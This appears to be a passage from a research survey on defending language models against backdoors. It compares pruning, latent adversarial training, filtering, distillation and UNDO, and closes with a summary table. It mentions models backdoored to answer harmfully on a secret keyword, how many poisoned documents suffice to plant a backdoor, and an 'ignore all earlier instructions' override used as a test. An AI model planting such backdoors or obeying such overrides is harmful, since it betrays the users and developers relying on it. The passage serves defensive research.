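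The best method also depends on the kind of trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six ways of choosing attention heads to remove, with a check on ordinary accuracy to avoid removing too many. Choosing heads by their gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while methods based on reinforcement learning or uncertainty estimates worked better when it was a writing style. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use. And no choice of heads would cleanly remove a backdoor that uses the same heads as normal language control, like the one Lasnier and colleagues examined.

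### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training starts from the fact that any trigger must act by changing the model's activations. Instead of searching for words that set off the behaviour, the training program searches for changes to the activations that do so, then trains the model to behave well in spite of them. If h is the activations, δ a limited disturbance and L the loss on the desired answer, the training looks for parameters θ that achieve

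min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, h + δ) ]

The inner search makes good behaviour as difficult as possible, and the outer training restores that behaviour. The developer needs a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour to guide the search, but does not need to know the trigger.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested latent adversarial training on five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. Ordinary preference training with DPO mostly failed to remove the backdoors and made one slightly stronger. Disturbing the models' activations during the same training greatly improved answers to prompts containing the keyword in all five models, and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

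The backdoors may have survived the new training. A separate reward model gave safer answers higher scores, and for four of the backdoors, answers still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower with the keyword than without it. When the researchers trained on approximate guesses at the keywords, the gap shrank to less than one point for four backdoors but was still 3.4 for the fifth. An odd keyword might slightly lower the score even in a model without a backdoor, though probably not by that much.

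The researchers tested relearning only on unlearned knowledge of biology and hacking, so it's unknown how well the backdoor repairs would last. They repeatedly trained each model on two examples from the forget set, for up to 20 updates. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost score after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with disturbed activations. Disturbing the activations made the forgetting somewhat more durable, but most of the lost performance still returned quickly.

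### When the developer can train again

Filtering the training data and retraining prevents the association from forming, so later training cannot revive it. It is also the most expensive option, and it works only if the filter catches enough bad examples. Judging by the results of Souly and colleagues, a filter that catches 90% of 500 poisoned documents leaves 50, which is probably too few for a backdoor. The same filter would leave 250 out of 2,500, which was enough at every model size they trained from scratch.

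Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each next token, can approach the same result without sorting all the data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to show why matching a clean model's behaviour is not enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a clean model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the clean one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text.

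When both models were trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the clean model learned it. A student that started from random parameters and imitated the same clean model learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. Both students had learned from the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's parameters. An arithmetic experiment that aimed to remove multiplication and division gave the same result.

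Developers usually have no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues made the teacher by applying an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh student on its outputs. The student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the teacher in every case, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance depended on how well the teacher had unlearned the ability. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, and its students resisted relearning less well. The best arithmetic teacher, made with MaxEnt, kept 80% accuracy and got 1.3% of the unwanted problems right. MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible token equal probability on the forget set.

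Training a fresh student costs nearly as much as retraining. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the size normally used to start training, α sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. In the main comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so a parameter of 0.50 would shrink to 0.20 and receive a little noise. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as teacher until the student regains at least 95% of its performance on the material to keep, or has gone once through the training data. The idea resembles the weight-noise method for image classifiers, but the repair uses the teacher's outputs instead of labelled examples.

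More damage gave more lasting removal and required more repair. Lee and colleagues scored the result as

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the unwanted task after relearning. If the unlearned model relearned to 80% accuracy, the filtered one to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, the score would be 0.75. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute. It required labels for only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas perfect filtering requires somebody to check all of it.

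The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking, with α at 0.25. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pre-training data. That is plausible, but they did not show that a longer repair would recover the lost performance.

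It is also uncertain how well distillation would remove a rare trigger. Korean made up half of the small model's training data, while a backdoor can come from a few hundred documents. A student trained from scratch would probably not learn a backdoor if the distillation text never contained the trigger. With UNDO, however, the student keeps part of the old parameters, and text without the trigger might restore the model's other abilities while barely changing what remains of the backdoor. If the distillation text does include the poisoned documents, the result depends largely on whether the teacher still responds to the trigger.

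Distilling new behaviour into the same parameters gives weaker assurance than starting afresh. *DUET* (2026), a method unrelated to the benchmark of that name, teaches a model to answer as it would if its prompt told it to withhold certain knowledge. On questions about Harry Potter, the trained model's score rose only from 5.98 to 7.27 when a user told it to ignore all earlier instructions. When the restriction was only in the prompt, the same request raised the score from 4.52 to 37.62, close to the unrestricted model's 40. The training clearly protects against that kind of request. But the bilingual model had also learned to behave like a clean one, and a little Korean still exposed what it had retained.

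| Method | Knowledge needed | Immediate effect | Durability tested | Damage to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of the situation with correct answers | Hint-following cut from 70.3% to 5.9% | 35.5% after 2,000 bad examples; 11.1% after unrelated data | Slight on GPT-OSS-20B; larger on Qwen3-4B |
| Gradient ascent | The original bad examples | Hint-following cut to 44.7% | Rises further with more bad examples | Severe on Qwen3-4B when questions had hints |
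| Reinforcement learning | A way to score answers | Hint-following cut to 6.6% | 36.3% after 2,000 bad examples; 12.4% after unrelated data | Slight on GPT-OSS-20B; severe on Qwen3-4B without prior fine-tuning |
| PEARL | A way to score answers and a supply of bad ones | Hint-following cut to 2.0% | 21.8% after 2,000 bad examples; 4.1% after unrelated data | None on GPT-OSS-20B; some on Qwen3-4B |
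| Removing a different backdoor | One known trigger, probably similar to the unknown one | Suppresses some backdoors, but rarely fixed sentences | No reactivation test | Within about two points of the control |
| Pruning | None about the trigger | About 2% success for one backdoor; another persisted or grew | Not established | MMLU near guessing in the 2% case |
| Latent adversarial training | A rough idea of the behaviour | Much safer answers to triggered prompts | For unlearned knowledge, two examples closed 59.9% of the gap | Less than one point on MMLU compared with DPO |
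| Filtering and retraining | Nearly all the bad examples | The association does not form | The standard for comparison; can still learn the behaviour afresh | Little, if the filter spares useful data; highest cost |
| Unlearning, then distillation | A small labelled set and a large body of text | Keeps the unlearned model's behaviour | Matched filtering in small models; less clear in Gemma-2-2B | 4.88% lower MMLU in Gemma-2-2B |
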